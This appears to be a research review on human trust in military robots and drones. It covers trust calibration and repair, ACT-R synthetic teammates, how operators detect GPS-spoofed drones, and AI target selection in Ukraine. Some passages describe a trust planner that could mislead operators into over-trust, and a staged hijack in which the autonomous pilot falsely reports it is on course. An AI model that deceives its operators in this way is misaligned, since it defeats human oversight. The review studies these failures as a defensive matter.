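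In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people in a simulated emergency were more likely to follow a robot whose directions differed from the movement of the crowd if the robot explained them. That would help people if the robot was directing them to a better exit, but would harm them otherwise.

At the table, people stepped in more often when the robot reached for a valuable object, but higher stakes had the opposite effect in the smoke. A likely reason is that people at the table could safely move the glass themselves, while people in the smoke had to choose between the robot and a doorway that might have led towards the fire. A model based only on the robot's performance leaves out this choice, time pressure and the robot's apparent authority. Designers would need to test such a model with people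 under realistic pressure before using it in a weapon system, because its errors could be largest in an emergency.

### Maximum, calibrated or sufficient trust

The simulated wine glass shows that maximising trust is the wrong goal for a planner. Calibrating trust is a better goal, but it doesn't settle whether a machine is good enough for the job. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) propose that teams aim for enough trust for the task. They call this "satisficing", meaning accepting what is good enough instead of seeking the maximum.

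Suppose a drone identifies 70 percent of vehicles correctly and the operator expects it to get 50 percent right. Counting traffic on a road requires 60 percent accuracy, and choosing targets requires 95 percent.

| Objective | Counting traffic | Choosing targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximise trust | Raise it towards 100% | Raise it towards 100% |
| Calibrate trust | Raise it to 70% | Raise it to 70% |
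| Make trust sufficient | Raise it to at least 60% | Have a person identify the targets |

The third objective is useful in the right-hand column because no level of trust makes this drone suitable for choosing targets, so the team has to change the task. Webb and Hunt would do this through variable autonomy, in which a person temporarily takes over some of the machine's decisions. They also list ways to dampen trust, such as warning the team that conditions exceed the robot's abilities.

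Aiming for sufficient trust could be dangerous unless the machine's actual capability limits how far trust may rise. A planner told only to raise trust to the level the mission needs would try to persuade the operator that the drone was right 95 percent of the time, even if it wasn't. Sufficient trust therefore works best as an addition to calibration. To apply the limit, the team needs a current estimate of the machine's capability, which is hard to get when an enemy is interfering with the sensors.

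Webb and Hunt argue that if a robot watching a building comes across a civilian who needs help, a person should make the moral decision about whether to abandon the original task. They doubt that robots can align themselves with human values in dangerous settings without continued human direction. Bhat and colleagues' adaptive robot learned a single trade-off between health and time from dozens of similar choices, a much narrower task than judging an unfamiliar situation like the civilian's.

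The team should agree before the mission on when control will change hands. For example, an unreliable drone flying near civilians should have less autonomy than a slow rover mapping an empty building. But jamming or a busy fight can make a handover impossible, so the plan must also cover what the robot does when nobody can take control.

Webb and Hunt propose estimating trust during the mission from several signs. One candidate is how closely a person's movements match a robot's. In an experiment where 22 people each worked with two robots, this measure correlated with the change in trust from before the mission to after it. The measure is attractive because it doesn't interrupt anyone, but it needs testing in rubble or under fire, where people have other reasons to move differently from a robot. Nobody has yet tested the framework as a whole.

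A planner can also treat trust as a condition to satisfy, separate from the reward. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) combines a trust POMDP with a formal language for stating requirements about both the robot's estimates and its surroundings. For example, a designer could require that the robot enter a risky area only when it estimates that trust is high enough. In this model, trust changes with how the robot handles incidents and whether the person takes over. A stated requirement is easier to inspect than a bonus in a reward function, but its usefulness depends on how accurately the robot estimates trust.

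When trust is too low, the robot can try to repair it with an apology, an explanation, a denial or a promise to do better. Webb and Hunt report mixed evidence on all four and no clear best option. Explanations work less well after a serious failure, and apologies tend to lose their effect over time. The best time to attempt a repair is uncertain, however. In one simulated office evacuation, apologies and promises restored trust when the robot made them as it asked people to follow it again, but not when it made them right after its mistake.

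Trust repair improves calibration only if trust has fallen below the level the robot's reliability warrants. After a software update has fixed a fault, explaining the update could let the operator rely on the robot again without first watching it succeed many times. If the fault is still there, an apology that restores trust makes calibration worse.

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) found a similar gap between trust and performance in simulated teams of two to ten members. In a scenario with an unreliable robot, average trust was the highest, at 73, but the team completed only 33 percent of its tasks. Productivity was highest in a scenario about recovering trust, which had the lowest trust, at 38. The simulated teams repaired trust through transparency and communication, which may have kept it high despite the failures. The result depends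 on rules the modeller chose, so it is a reason to check real teams for the same pattern but does not establish how common the pattern is.

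## A cognitive model as a crew member in a three-person drone team

Guo and Yang's count of a robot's successes and failures leaves out whether the operator saw each failure, understood the message about it, or still remembers it an hour later. A cognitive model simulates these steps. Researchers mostly build such models to explain or predict what people do, but the US Air Force Research Laboratory also used one as the pilot in a three-person drone team whose other two members were human.

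### How ACT-R simulates a person

A cognitive architecture is software that represents the parts of the mind that stay the same from task to task, such as how memories fade and how long it takes to shift attention. Researchers add the knowledge needed for one task, and the resulting model can perform that task on a computer. *Tracing Pilots' Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling* (Klaproth, Vernaleken and colleagues, 2020) describes ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) as the most comprehensive and widely used architecture.

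ACT-R's declarative memory stores facts, such as the altitude limit at the next target. Each fact has an activation level, which rises when the model uses the fact and decays over time. The model recalls facts with high activation quickly, but may fail to recall a fact whose activation has dropped too far.

Its procedural memory stores production rules, which pair a condition with an action. One rule might be to look at the warning display if an alarm has sounded. Only one rule can fire at a time, and each takes about 50 milliseconds of simulated time. When several rules fit, the model usually picks the one with the highest utility, which it learns from results:

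U_new = U_old + α · (R − U_old)

Here R is the reward that followed and α is the learning rate. *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025) gives the default rate as 0.2. At that rate, a reward of 10 raises a rule's utility from 5 to 6.

Other modules limit perception and action. The model must direct its attention to part of a screen before reading it, and a formula sets how long a simulated hand takes to move the mouse to a button. A designer could use such a model to estimate whether an operator has time to read a warning, recall the procedure and press the right button.

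Instance-based learning is a simpler theory of how people decide from experience. Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere proposed it in 2003 in *Instance-based learning in dynamic decision making* and built it as an ACT-R model. In this theory, people remember past cases as instances, each combining a situation, a decision and how well the decision turned out. They judge their options by the outcomes they recall from similar situations.

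*CoAX* (2026) uses the theory to model how people interpret AI explanations. In its version, the activation of a memory depends on its age Δt and a decay rate λ:

A = −λ · ln(Δt)

*Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory* (2026) describes how activation leads to a decision. The chance of recalling memory i, and the value of an option, are

P_i = exp(A_i / τ) / Σ exp(A_j / τ)  and  V = Σ P_i · x_i

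where x_i is the remembered outcome and τ sets how random recall is.

Suppose a drone succeeded 40, 30, 20 and 10 minutes ago and failed 2 minutes ago. If λ and τ are both 0.5 (chosen to keep the arithmetic simple), each memory's weight is 1 divided by its age. Counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, the operator values relying on the drone at 0.29. An hour later, with no new experience, this value rises to 0.75, because the failure is no longer much more recent than the successes. Guo and Yang's model would give the same trust at both times. If people behave like this, an operator could go back to relying on a faulty drone just because time has passed.

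### What the extra detail costs

Akash and colleagues' estimate of low or high trust is much cheaper to build and run than a full ACT-R model.

| | Two-state trust estimate | ACT-R model of the operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it predicts | Whether the operator will agree with the next recommendation | What the operator looks at, recalls and does, in what order and when |
| Data needed to build it | Thousands of decisions by other people | An expert analysis of the task and rules for each step |
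| Data needed during use | Each answer | A running record of displays, messages and the operator's actions |
| Computation | One short calculation per answer | A continuous simulation that has to keep pace with the operator |

An instance-based model falls in between, since it needs a record of past cases and outcomes but no rules for moving a mouse.

The two-state estimate treats every refusal as a sign of low trust. An ACT-R model might instead attribute the refusal to an important message arriving while the operator was busy setting the altitude. The remedy would then be to repeat the message rather than build trust. But different sets of rules can produce the same behaviour, so a model that correctly predicts the refusal may still explain it wrongly.

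### The drone task and its synthetic pilot

The Air Force's model worked in a simulator based on the ground control station of the Predator drone. The crew has to photograph 11 to 13 ground targets in a 40-minute mission. A navigator plans the route and sets limits on speed and altitude, a pilot flies the aircraft, and a photographer adjusts the camera. They communicate by text chat.

Each photograph takes three exchanges. The navigator tells the pilot about the target, the pilot and photographer agree on an altitude and speed that suit the camera, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good. If any crew member waits to be asked, the aircraft may reach the target before the camera is ready.

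The synthetic pilot was one of the largest cognitive models ever built, with about 2,400 production rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. *Maintaining Team Training Efficacy with Autonomous Synthetic Teammates* (Myers, 2016) explains how it chose a waypoint from an alphabetical list of 109. If the screen showed BEP and the target was BEO, the model compared O and P by recalling the groups of letters that contain them. It stored the alphabet in six groups, based on evidence that people remember it in the phrases of the alphabet song.

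Ordinary software could make this comparison instantly, but the developers wanted human delays and mistakes because the pilot was meant for training, and people who practise with a perfect partner learn to expect one. The model also had a humanlike bottleneck, in that it could not adjust the controls while processing a message because its language and flying components shared one set of production rules.

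### Ten teams with a synthetic pilot

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared ten teams that had the synthetic pilot with ten that had an inexperienced human pilot and ten that had an expert from the research staff as pilot. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016), the final report on the experiment, gives the average scores.

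| Measure | Synthetic pilot | Novice human pilot | Expert human pilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Rated quality of teamwork (1–5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| General status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The finding that synthetic teams performed as well as all-human ones is based on the first row, where the difference between 293 and 249 was not statistically significant. With ten teams in each group, the true difference could be substantial in either direction. Synthetic teams also got worse between the first and last missions, while novice teams stayed about the same and expert-led teams improved.

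Target processing efficiency starts at 1,000 for each target and loses one point for every second the aircraft spends near it and 200 points for a missed photograph. The synthetic teams' 46-point deficit could therefore mean 46 extra seconds near every target or a missed photograph at about one target in four.

In four missions, technical faults stopped the synthetic pilot from interacting with its crew, and the researchers replaced the scores for those missions with statistical estimates. This is reasonable for studying teamwork, but a pilot that stopped responding in 8 percent of missions would be a serious problem for a real crew.

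In 120 test runs with simple software teammates, the synthetic pilot scored 889, higher than the human novices' average. When it later worked with human teammates, it scored 608, even though Cooke and colleagues had given them a template for their messages because the pilot could not interpret everything people might write.

Cooke and colleagues attribute the synthetic teams' slower work to poor coordination. The expert pilot asked for information and passed it on before anyone needed it. The synthetic pilot was poor at anticipating what its teammates needed to know, and its crews began to anticipate poorly too. The paper describes these teams as requesting information more than offering it. The counts only partly support this, because the synthetic teams asked about each other's status less often than the other teams did, about 5.5 times in the first mission compared with 14.2 for the novices.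 They may just have communicated less. However, these questions became rarer over the missions in the human teams but not in the synthetic teams, perhaps because people in the human teams learned to provide the information unasked.

Myers concludes that the synthetic pilot could replace a person in training without making the training less effective. The photographers and navigators scored about as well overall with the model as with a novice human, but these scores come from missions flown with the model. To show that the training works, the researchers would have to test the same trainees afterwards with a human pilot, ideally one who wrote messages without a template.

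The model took over a decade and millions of dollars to build. Its developers expect the language component to work in most other settings, but the part that flies the drone is useful only for this task.

### Training crews for an agent that fails

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) later used the same simulator in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* to study what training helps people when the autonomous pilot or its equipment fails. They told 30 pairs of participants that their pilot was a computer program, but it was actually a researcher in another room following a script, which let the experimenters stage failures on cue.

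Ten teams received each kind of training, which took a little over an hour. Control training covered only the basic task. In coordination training, the pilot requested or sent important information after 20 seconds instead of 60, to set an example for the others. In trust-calibration training, participants learned that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes. They also saw it respond late, and a researcher told them to send the message again.

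Each team then flew five missions. The automation failures affected equipment, for example by removing flight data from the photographer's screen, so someone else had to pass the data on. The autonomy failures affected the pilot's understanding or decisions. In two, the pilot misunderstood messages or applied the wrong settings. The third was a simulated cyberattack in the last mission. The pilot flew towards an enemy waypoint while reporting that it was on course, and the crew had ten minutes to notice and alert an outside intelligence contact.

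| Compared with control training | Coordination training | Trust-calibration training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation failures overcome | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Autonomy failures overcome | More | No improvement |
| Target processing efficiency | Higher | No significant difference |
| Information offered per request | More | No significant difference |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No significant difference | Higher |

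Coordination training helped with the pilot's failures, but neither it nor trust training helped with equipment failures. Johnson and colleagues had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and trust training to help with the pilot's. They suggest that coordination training made people quicker at routine exchanges but gave them no practice in finding a new route for information when the usual one was cut.

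The trust training kept trust steady through the failures, but the study did not measure how much trust the pilot deserved. People whose trust fell after several failures may have judged the pilot more accurately. Scores on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill did not differ significantly between the groups.

Even well-calibrated trust might not have helped much here, because only the pilot could fly the aircraft, so participants had to work with it or give up. The trust training also taught them to keep sending messages to the pilot, which suits a pilot that misunderstands but not a hijacked one that sends false reports. Each team faced only three autonomy failures, so the advantage of coordination training is based on 30 cases per group, of which only ten were cyberattacks.

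The hidden human also limits what the experiment can show. Cooke and colleagues had earlier told half of 20 all-human teams that their pilot was synthetic. Those participants rated the pilot more highly than the others did, but 90 percent of them said on a questionnaire that they had suspected the pilot was a person, although the question itself may have suggested the idea. Johnson and colleagues' results are good evidence about how crews respond to a scripted partner they have been told is a machine, but weaker evidence about crews working with real software, which could fail in unscripted ways.

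### Following an operator with a model

A cognitive model can also run alongside a person and compare the person's actions with its own predictions. Klaproth and colleagues did this with aircrew, mostly military pilots, who handled air traffic messages and equipment alerts in a flight simulator.

When a fuel pump failed, for example, the ACT-R model registered the alert sound and started a timer. It then simulated turning to the warning display, reading the message, opening the checklist and remembering the first item, which was to switch off the pump. After 25 seconds it checked whether the pilot had done so. If not, an assistant could repeat the alert.

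This model predicted that pilots would respond correctly every time, and that prediction was right in 72 percent of 210 cases from 21 people. A second version used an electrode cap to estimate whether each pilot's brain had processed the sound as relevant. If the brain signal suggested it had not, the model no longer predicted a correct response, and accuracy rose to 87 percent.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the scoring gave the model credit when the brain signal corrected a wrong prediction, but did not count against it when the signal looked irrelevant and the pilot responded correctly anyway. The signal explained 30 of the 58 cases, and a coin toss would have explained about 29. A better test would be whether the signal looked irrelevant more often for alerts that pilots missed than for alerts they answered. Klaproth and colleagues also ran the analysis after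 the flights, so nobody received help from it.

Instance-based models are easier to fit to an individual, because the computer can put the person's own choices and results into the model's memory. *Personalized Model-Driven Interventions for Decisions From Experience* describes this method for cyber defence. The model tracks an individual's decisions in real time and is used to select which signals to send them. In cyber deception, that individual is the attacker, and the signals are meant to deter them. An enemy who could observe a drone operator's decisions might use the same method to choose when to send a false message.

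The 2025 survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* describes an instance-based model of how trust calibration develops as people gain experience with a task. It also finds that studies in the field often don't test with people in realistic, changing conditions.

### Language models that write the operator model

Few people have tried cognitive models in real control rooms, partly because writing the rules by hand takes so much work. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, have a language model write the ACT-R code instead. Their system is for nuclear power plants, where operators click through many screens to find a valve or a reading.

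The system first maps the steps of a written procedure to a path through positions on the screens. A language model then turns this path into an ACT-R "twin" of the operator, which simulates searching, remembering and clicking. The system uses the twin's times to estimate the risk that the operator will run late, assuming that real times follow a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.28. If the twin's median time is 60 seconds and the plant allows 90, the operator has about a 7 percent chance of taking too long.

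Another part of the system uses a language model to estimate the chance of a mental error. If the combined risk is high, the system can only suggest actions, and a person has to approve them. This keeps the person in charge, but it also gives an operator the system rates as overloaded one more thing to check.

Xiao and colleagues report that the predicted times closely matched those of graduate students in a reactor simulator. They mention three students when describing the experiment but six when discussing the results. Either number is small, and none of the students was a working operator. The experiment is evidence that the twin can predict how long a procedure takes, but not that its advice prevents errors, because it did not compare people with and without the system's help. Speed is also a problem, since the error estimate can take up to 150 seconds in a complex situation, longer than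 most estimates of the time the Patriot crew had in 2003.

*ATIM* (2026) has the narrower aim of predicting operators' action times in digital nuclear control rooms from measurable features of the interface. Designers could use such predictions before anyone operates the plant, so the calculations would not need to be fast.

Language models can also assist an operator directly. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) describes an assistant that prompts a person supervising a search drone. A preliminary simulator test compared seven people's mental demand, effort and frustration with and without the assistant. A test that small could reveal problems with the prompts but could not establish how much the assistant reduces workload.

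More direct evidence on when to ask for help comes from a system with no cognitive model of the operator's memory or attention. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot learned from data to predict how useful an operator's intervention would be. Participants supervised a physical robot while sorting objects into categories. Compared with a rule that asked for help whenever a measure crossed a threshold, the learned policy interrupted people less often, and the robot made more progress per request. To be worth adding, a cognitive model would have to time requests better than this policy or work in situations with too little data to learn from, such as rare failures and attacks.

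## Hijacked and jammed drones: what the operator can detect

Spoofing, or sending a drone false satellite navigation signals, can leave the operator's map looking normal while the drone flies somewhere else. Jamming instead blocks the signals, leaving a gap that the operator may notice.

The operator therefore learns least from the display when it looks normal, and cannot rule out an attack on that basis. Suppose an attacker hijacks one flight in 50. If half of all hijackings produced a visible error, a normal display would lower the probability of a hijacking from 2 percent to about 1 percent. If hijackings never produced a visible error, the probability would stay at 2 percent however long the operator watched.

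Many operators may be slow to suspect that a drone has been hijacked or jammed. *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (2019) notes that armed forces normally train operators to trust their systems. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) asked 30 student pilots about their confidence in GPS before simulated attacks, and the average was 4.78 out of 6. The most qualified students were the most confident, though the difference was not significant at the 5 percent level. Pilots who do notice a problem may also blame the wrong cause. In one scenario the displayed speed fell to zero soon after take-off, and the researchers expected pilots to suspect the engine first.

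### Comparing the camera with the map

A team at Duke University, including Haibei Zhu, Mahmoud Elfar, Miroslav Pajic and Mary Cummings, used a drone's camera to give operators a second source of evidence. The camera shows the ground the drone is actually flying over, so an operator can compare the picture with the drone's position on the map. In the simulator that Duke's *Security-Aware Human-on-the-Loop CPS* describes, the two match in normal flight and differ during an attack.

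The team tested 36 people aged 19 to 34. Each flew two 18-minute missions, sending drones to targets, counting road intersections in the camera images and steering around hazards. Participants occasionally received a warning that a particular drone might have been hijacked. They could override that drone and send it home, or dismiss the warning.

| | Low task load | High task load |
| --- | --- | --- |
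| Drones | 3 | 6 |
| Targets | 6 | 9 |
| Hijacking warnings | 6 | 9 |
| False warnings among them | 3 | 4 |
| Average damage from hazards | 9.6 | 31.4 |

Participants recognised 78 percent of the real attacks and wrongly reported an attack after 16 percent of the false warnings. This gives a d′ of about 1.8, within the range found in the first convoy experiment. The result is good for people who had not been trained specifically to spot hijacked drones, but 12 of the 36 participants lost at least one drone.

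When participants decided that a drone was hijacked, they were right about 85 percent of the time, partly because just over half of the warnings were real. In service, real attacks might be much rarer. If only 50 warnings in 1,000 were real, operators with the same skill would catch 39 attacks and recall 152 healthy drones, so only about one recall in five would be correct. Their decisions to dismiss a warning would still almost always be right, since only 11 of the roughly 800 dismissed warnings would be real.

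The higher task load did not significantly affect how well people detected hijackings or counted intersections, but it more than tripled the damage from hazards. People seem to have prioritized those two tasks over steering. The team would have missed the extra damage if it had measured only detection.

Participants who spent longer on the warnings made more mistakes (a correlation of −0.375). The team interpreted this to mean that early decisions are better. But difficult cases take longer and produce more errors, so hurrying people might not help. People with more video game experience did better, which suggests that practice or selection could matter.

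The experiment tested how well people judge a warning, not whether they would notice an attack unaided. Every real attack came with a warning after 10 to 20 seconds, and the drone had turned at least 30 degrees off course. A slower drift with no warning would be much harder to catch, especially for someone watching six drones. The method also needs a genuine picture and recognisable ground, so it would work badly over open sea or in cloud.

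### How operators made the check

Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, counted 641 checks in this experiment and sorted them by what people compared.

| What people compared | Share of checks | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Road patterns | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Terrain, such as a coastline | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Landmarks, such as unusual buildings | 17.0% | 19.3% |

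Roads may be the best guide, but the difference in error rates is small enough to be due to chance. People also chose what to compare, and they may have used roads where the view was already easy to recognise.

Some participants steered a suspect drone towards a distinctive place before deciding. A single new waypoint therefore doesn't show whether the operator was checking the drone or just navigating. The team used hidden Markov models to infer such patterns from sequences of actions. Like the armour robot's model of trust and workload, these models infer hidden states from the operator's actions, but in this study no controller acts on the estimates.

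Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator is inspecting a drone. She has an 80 percent chance of continuing to inspect it at the next step and a 20 percent chance of switching to route planning. People who are inspecting set a waypoint 10 percent of the time, and people who are planning do so 80 percent of the time. If her next action is to set a waypoint, the probability that she has switched to planning is

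(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67 percent

Her later actions would raise or lower this estimate. Boussemart, Cummings and colleagues (2011) found that such models describe supervisory control best when the computer finds the states without labels from researchers. Researchers still have to interpret each state.

In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) modeled how operators detect hijackings and found two dominant strategies. Neither strategy produced significantly more correct detections than the other. With 36 participants, this result does not prove that the strategies are equally good, but it gives designers little reason to make everyone use the same one.

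Fitting a model to one operator would take much longer than fitting one to a group. Zhu (2021), in *Development and Comparison of Operator Strategy Models*, found that 30 or more action sequences were enough to represent the players of a supervisory control game. If a model of one person needed a similar number, and each sequence was an 18-minute mission, that person would have to fly for about nine hours.

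### A planner that decides when to ask

The Duke team also built a planner that chooses a drone's route and when to ask a person to check its location. Instead of using the hidden Markov models, the planner represents the operator with a single probability for each pair of places, the chance that a person will judge correctly whether the camera and the map show the same place.

To estimate these probabilities, the researchers showed people 100 pairs of map locations and asked how similar each pair looked. They trained a model to predict the ratings from the roads, terrain and landmarks. The planner assigns a high probability of confusion to places that look alike. This is reasonable, but people can often tell two similar places apart if they look carefully, so a similarity rating is not the same as an error rate.

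The planner divides the map into squares and tracks the drone's estimated position separately from its true one. In the team's model, an attacker can shift each move by at most one compass direction, because automatic checks would catch anything larger. If the drone's estimated position is four squares north of where it started, its true position could be any of nine squares across that row.

The drone cannot know what the attacker has done, so its plan must not depend on the attacker's actions. *Security-Aware Synthesis Using Delayed-Action Games* (Elfar, Wang and Pajic, 2019) solves this with a calculation in which the drone makes all its moves up to the next check before the software works out what the attacker could have done. The planner looks for the route and check time with the best chance of success against the worst possible attack.

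On an 8-by-8 map, the best time for the first check was the fourth move if attacks could begin after the second move, and the third if they could begin after the first. Checking too early is less useful, probably because the camera on a drone that is only slightly off course shows almost the same ground as it would on course. Checking too late gives the attacker time to push the drone into a hazard. In the harder case, no route could guarantee safety until a check at the sixth move.

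With fewer than three checks, the planner could not guarantee any chance of reaching the target against the worst attack. With three, the chance was between 33.7 and 94.4 percent, depending on what the attacker did. On the 10-by-10 map in the paper with Zhu, the drone needed more than four checks for any such guarantee. These figures assume a capable attacker, and Elfar and colleagues acknowledge that such plans are conservative. The plans would require just as many checks if nobody were attacking the drone.

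### Asking too often and too seldom

The following example shows why the number of checks matters. One operator monitors six drones flying at 20 metres per second on an 18-minute mission, and each check takes 20 seconds. An attacker turns one drone 45 degrees off course just after a check. The example also assumes that the operator wrongly reports an attack in 16 percent of checks on drones that are not under attack, as in the Duke experiment, and that these errors are independent.

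| Time between checks of each drone | Operator's time spent checking | Distance off course at the next check | Chance that a healthy drone is sent home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 minutes | 67% | 2.8 km | 65% |
| 6 minutes | 33% | 5.5 km | 41% |
| 9 minutes | 22% | 8.3 km | 29% |

Frequent checks limit how far a hijacked drone can stray, but they take most of the operator's time and produce many false recalls. An operator could ask for a second check before recalling a drone. If the errors were independent, this would reduce false recalls to 2.6 percent per pair of checks, but also reduce detection of real attacks from 78 to 61 percent. A better arrangement would probably combine a few scheduled checks with extra ones after a warning or before the drone approaches a hazard.

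The Duke planner can limit the number of checks, but its operator model leaves out workload, skill and the effect of repeating the task, so it treats a tired operator's tenth check like the first. A planner built for a different purpose already includes such factors. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a model of a surveillance drone whose operator varies in proficiency, workload and fatigue, and can ask the drone to circle if the images are poor. Combining the two planners would be a natural next step.

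In a small evaluation, people compared images of places where an attack could divert a drone from the shortest route and from the planner's safer one. Those with enough time found the places for the safer route harder to confuse with the target. Those in a hurry showed no such preference and said they often picked the upper image because they had no time to look at the lower one. The planner's advantage may therefore disappear when the operator is busiest. The evaluation used still images, so it does not show that the planner improves detection during a mission.

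The model also treats the drone's true position as known after a successful check, although the operator has only judged whether two places match. If the places don't match, someone still has to find out where the drone is. Building the model took about a minute of computing time for a check after five moves but more than 90 minutes for a check after eight, so an operator who changed the route in flight could not wait for a new long-range plan.

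Operators must also decide what to do after an attack. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, describes simulations with serving drone pilots at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Software detected attacks and suggested remedies, such as switching from GPS to inertial navigation, which is less accurate but does not depend on outside signals. The pilots found the detection useful, but some of their reactions surprised the designers. Models of operator behavior built without input from serving pilots could also fail to predict such reactions.

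### When the link is slow or lost

A camera check needs a working link, which an attacker may jam. A video delay can also cause false alarms. If the video arrives five seconds later than the position report, a drone flying at 20 metres per second will appear 100 metres ahead of what its camera shows, and an operator could mistake this for a hijacking. Engineers can avoid the problem by time-stamping both and showing each picture with the position from the same moment.

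If the link fails completely, the drone has to follow instructions that it received earlier. Each option has a different weakness.

| Instruction | What it depends on | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fly home | A correct position | False signals lead the drone elsewhere |
| Circle and wait | Fuel and a way to hold position | The drone drifts or runs out of fuel |
| Land | Safe ground below | The drone hits someone, or the enemy recovers it |
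| Continue the mission | Orders that are still valid | Nobody can stop the drone if the situation changes |

Flying home is a poor choice for a jammed drone if the attacker is also falsifying navigation signals, unless the drone has another way to find its position. For an armed drone, continuing the mission is the riskiest instruction, since civilians or friendly troops may have moved into the area. A sensible limit would let a drone navigate alone for longer than it may attack alone.

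After ten minutes without contact, a drone flying at 20 metres per second could be anywhere within 12 kilometres of its last confirmed position. When contact returns, the operator may instinctively trust the position that reappears on the map, so the display should mark it as unconfirmed until the operator has compared it with the camera image. The display should also list what the drone did during the gap and which navigation source it used. Otherwise the operator may resume supervision from a display that looks up to date, with an understanding of the mission that is ten minutes old.

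### Jamming and onboard guidance in Ukraine

Jamming has made the last stretch of flight a particular problem in Ukraine, because a pilot who loses the link near the target can no longer steer. Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) reports that in June 2026 pilots still flew most of the way by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and guided the drone over the final stretch. In *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), by the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment says that Ukraine increasingly uses drones that can finish a mission after jamming cuts the link.

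Jamming can also push armed forces towards a better control link instead of more onboard autonomy. Ukraine's National Guard has turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which gives a jammer no radio signal to block and keeps the pilot in control to the end. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these drones now make up 70 percent of those the Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence adviser, says that Russia's Geran attack drones can navigate using stored images of the terrain (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). This automates the comparison that the Duke participants made by eye. He also says that electronic defences over Kyiv stop drones that depend on GPS or radio but not autonomous ones (UNITED24 Media, *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed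 Drones*). Beskrestnov is well placed to know, but he advises one side in the war, and UNITED24 Media is a Ukrainian state outlet.

The most concrete evidence that a drone chose its own target comes from wreckage. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators examined this drone and others and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI select the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites The New York Times. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the investigators found an Nvidia computing module and readable object-recognition software.

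The equipment is strong evidence that the drone could recognise objects. The investigators inferred that the software chose the target on this flight. The deaths do not show that the software mistook civilians for a military target, because the drone was apparently heading for a petrol station and hit a wall first.

Evidence from drone makers is weaker. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that both sides use AI drones and shows one from the company The Fourth Law at a test site in central Ukraine. A test flight can show that the equipment works in conditions the maker chose, but not how often it selects the right target under fire. In the same article, President Zelenskyy warns that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year, but this is a forecast.

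With onboard guidance, the operator has to make the last useful decision earlier, so he may have to approve a target from farther away, with a worse view. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quotes someone who praises the technology because the AI can mark a target a kilometre away that the person may not even see. This helps if the mark is right, but a person who can't see the target can't independently check it. Decoys make this problem more serious. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) discusses both their use as a defence against AI guidance and the declining effect of jamming.

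If the video cuts out before impact, the operator also does not learn whether the drone hit the target he chose. After a hundred such flights, he could still have little idea how reliable the guidance is. A second drone filming the strike would give him some evidence, if its own link survived.

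## Fighter pilots working with AI pilots and drone wingmen

In Ukraine, onboard guidance usually takes over from the drone's pilot only near the target. US fighter programmes give software a larger role. Either AI flies the pilot's own aircraft while the pilot does other work in the cockpit, or the pilot directs several uncrewed aircraft nearby. In both cases the pilot has to decide how closely to watch the software, and researchers have tried to measure how much pilots rely on it by tracking their eyes, hands and heartbeats.

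### Dogfights in the X-62A

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, began its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) in 2019. Under the plan described in DARPA's *ACE*, the pilot sets the strategy and chooses targets and weapons, and the software handles the details of manoeuvring. ACE's test problem was the dogfight, a fight between aircraft within sight of each other. The programme's aims included improving the software and measuring, calibrating and predicting pilots' trust in it.

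In 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four organisations then flew their software on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, in December 2022, at first against simulated opponents. The software behaved somewhat differently in the air than in simulation, but there were no major problems.

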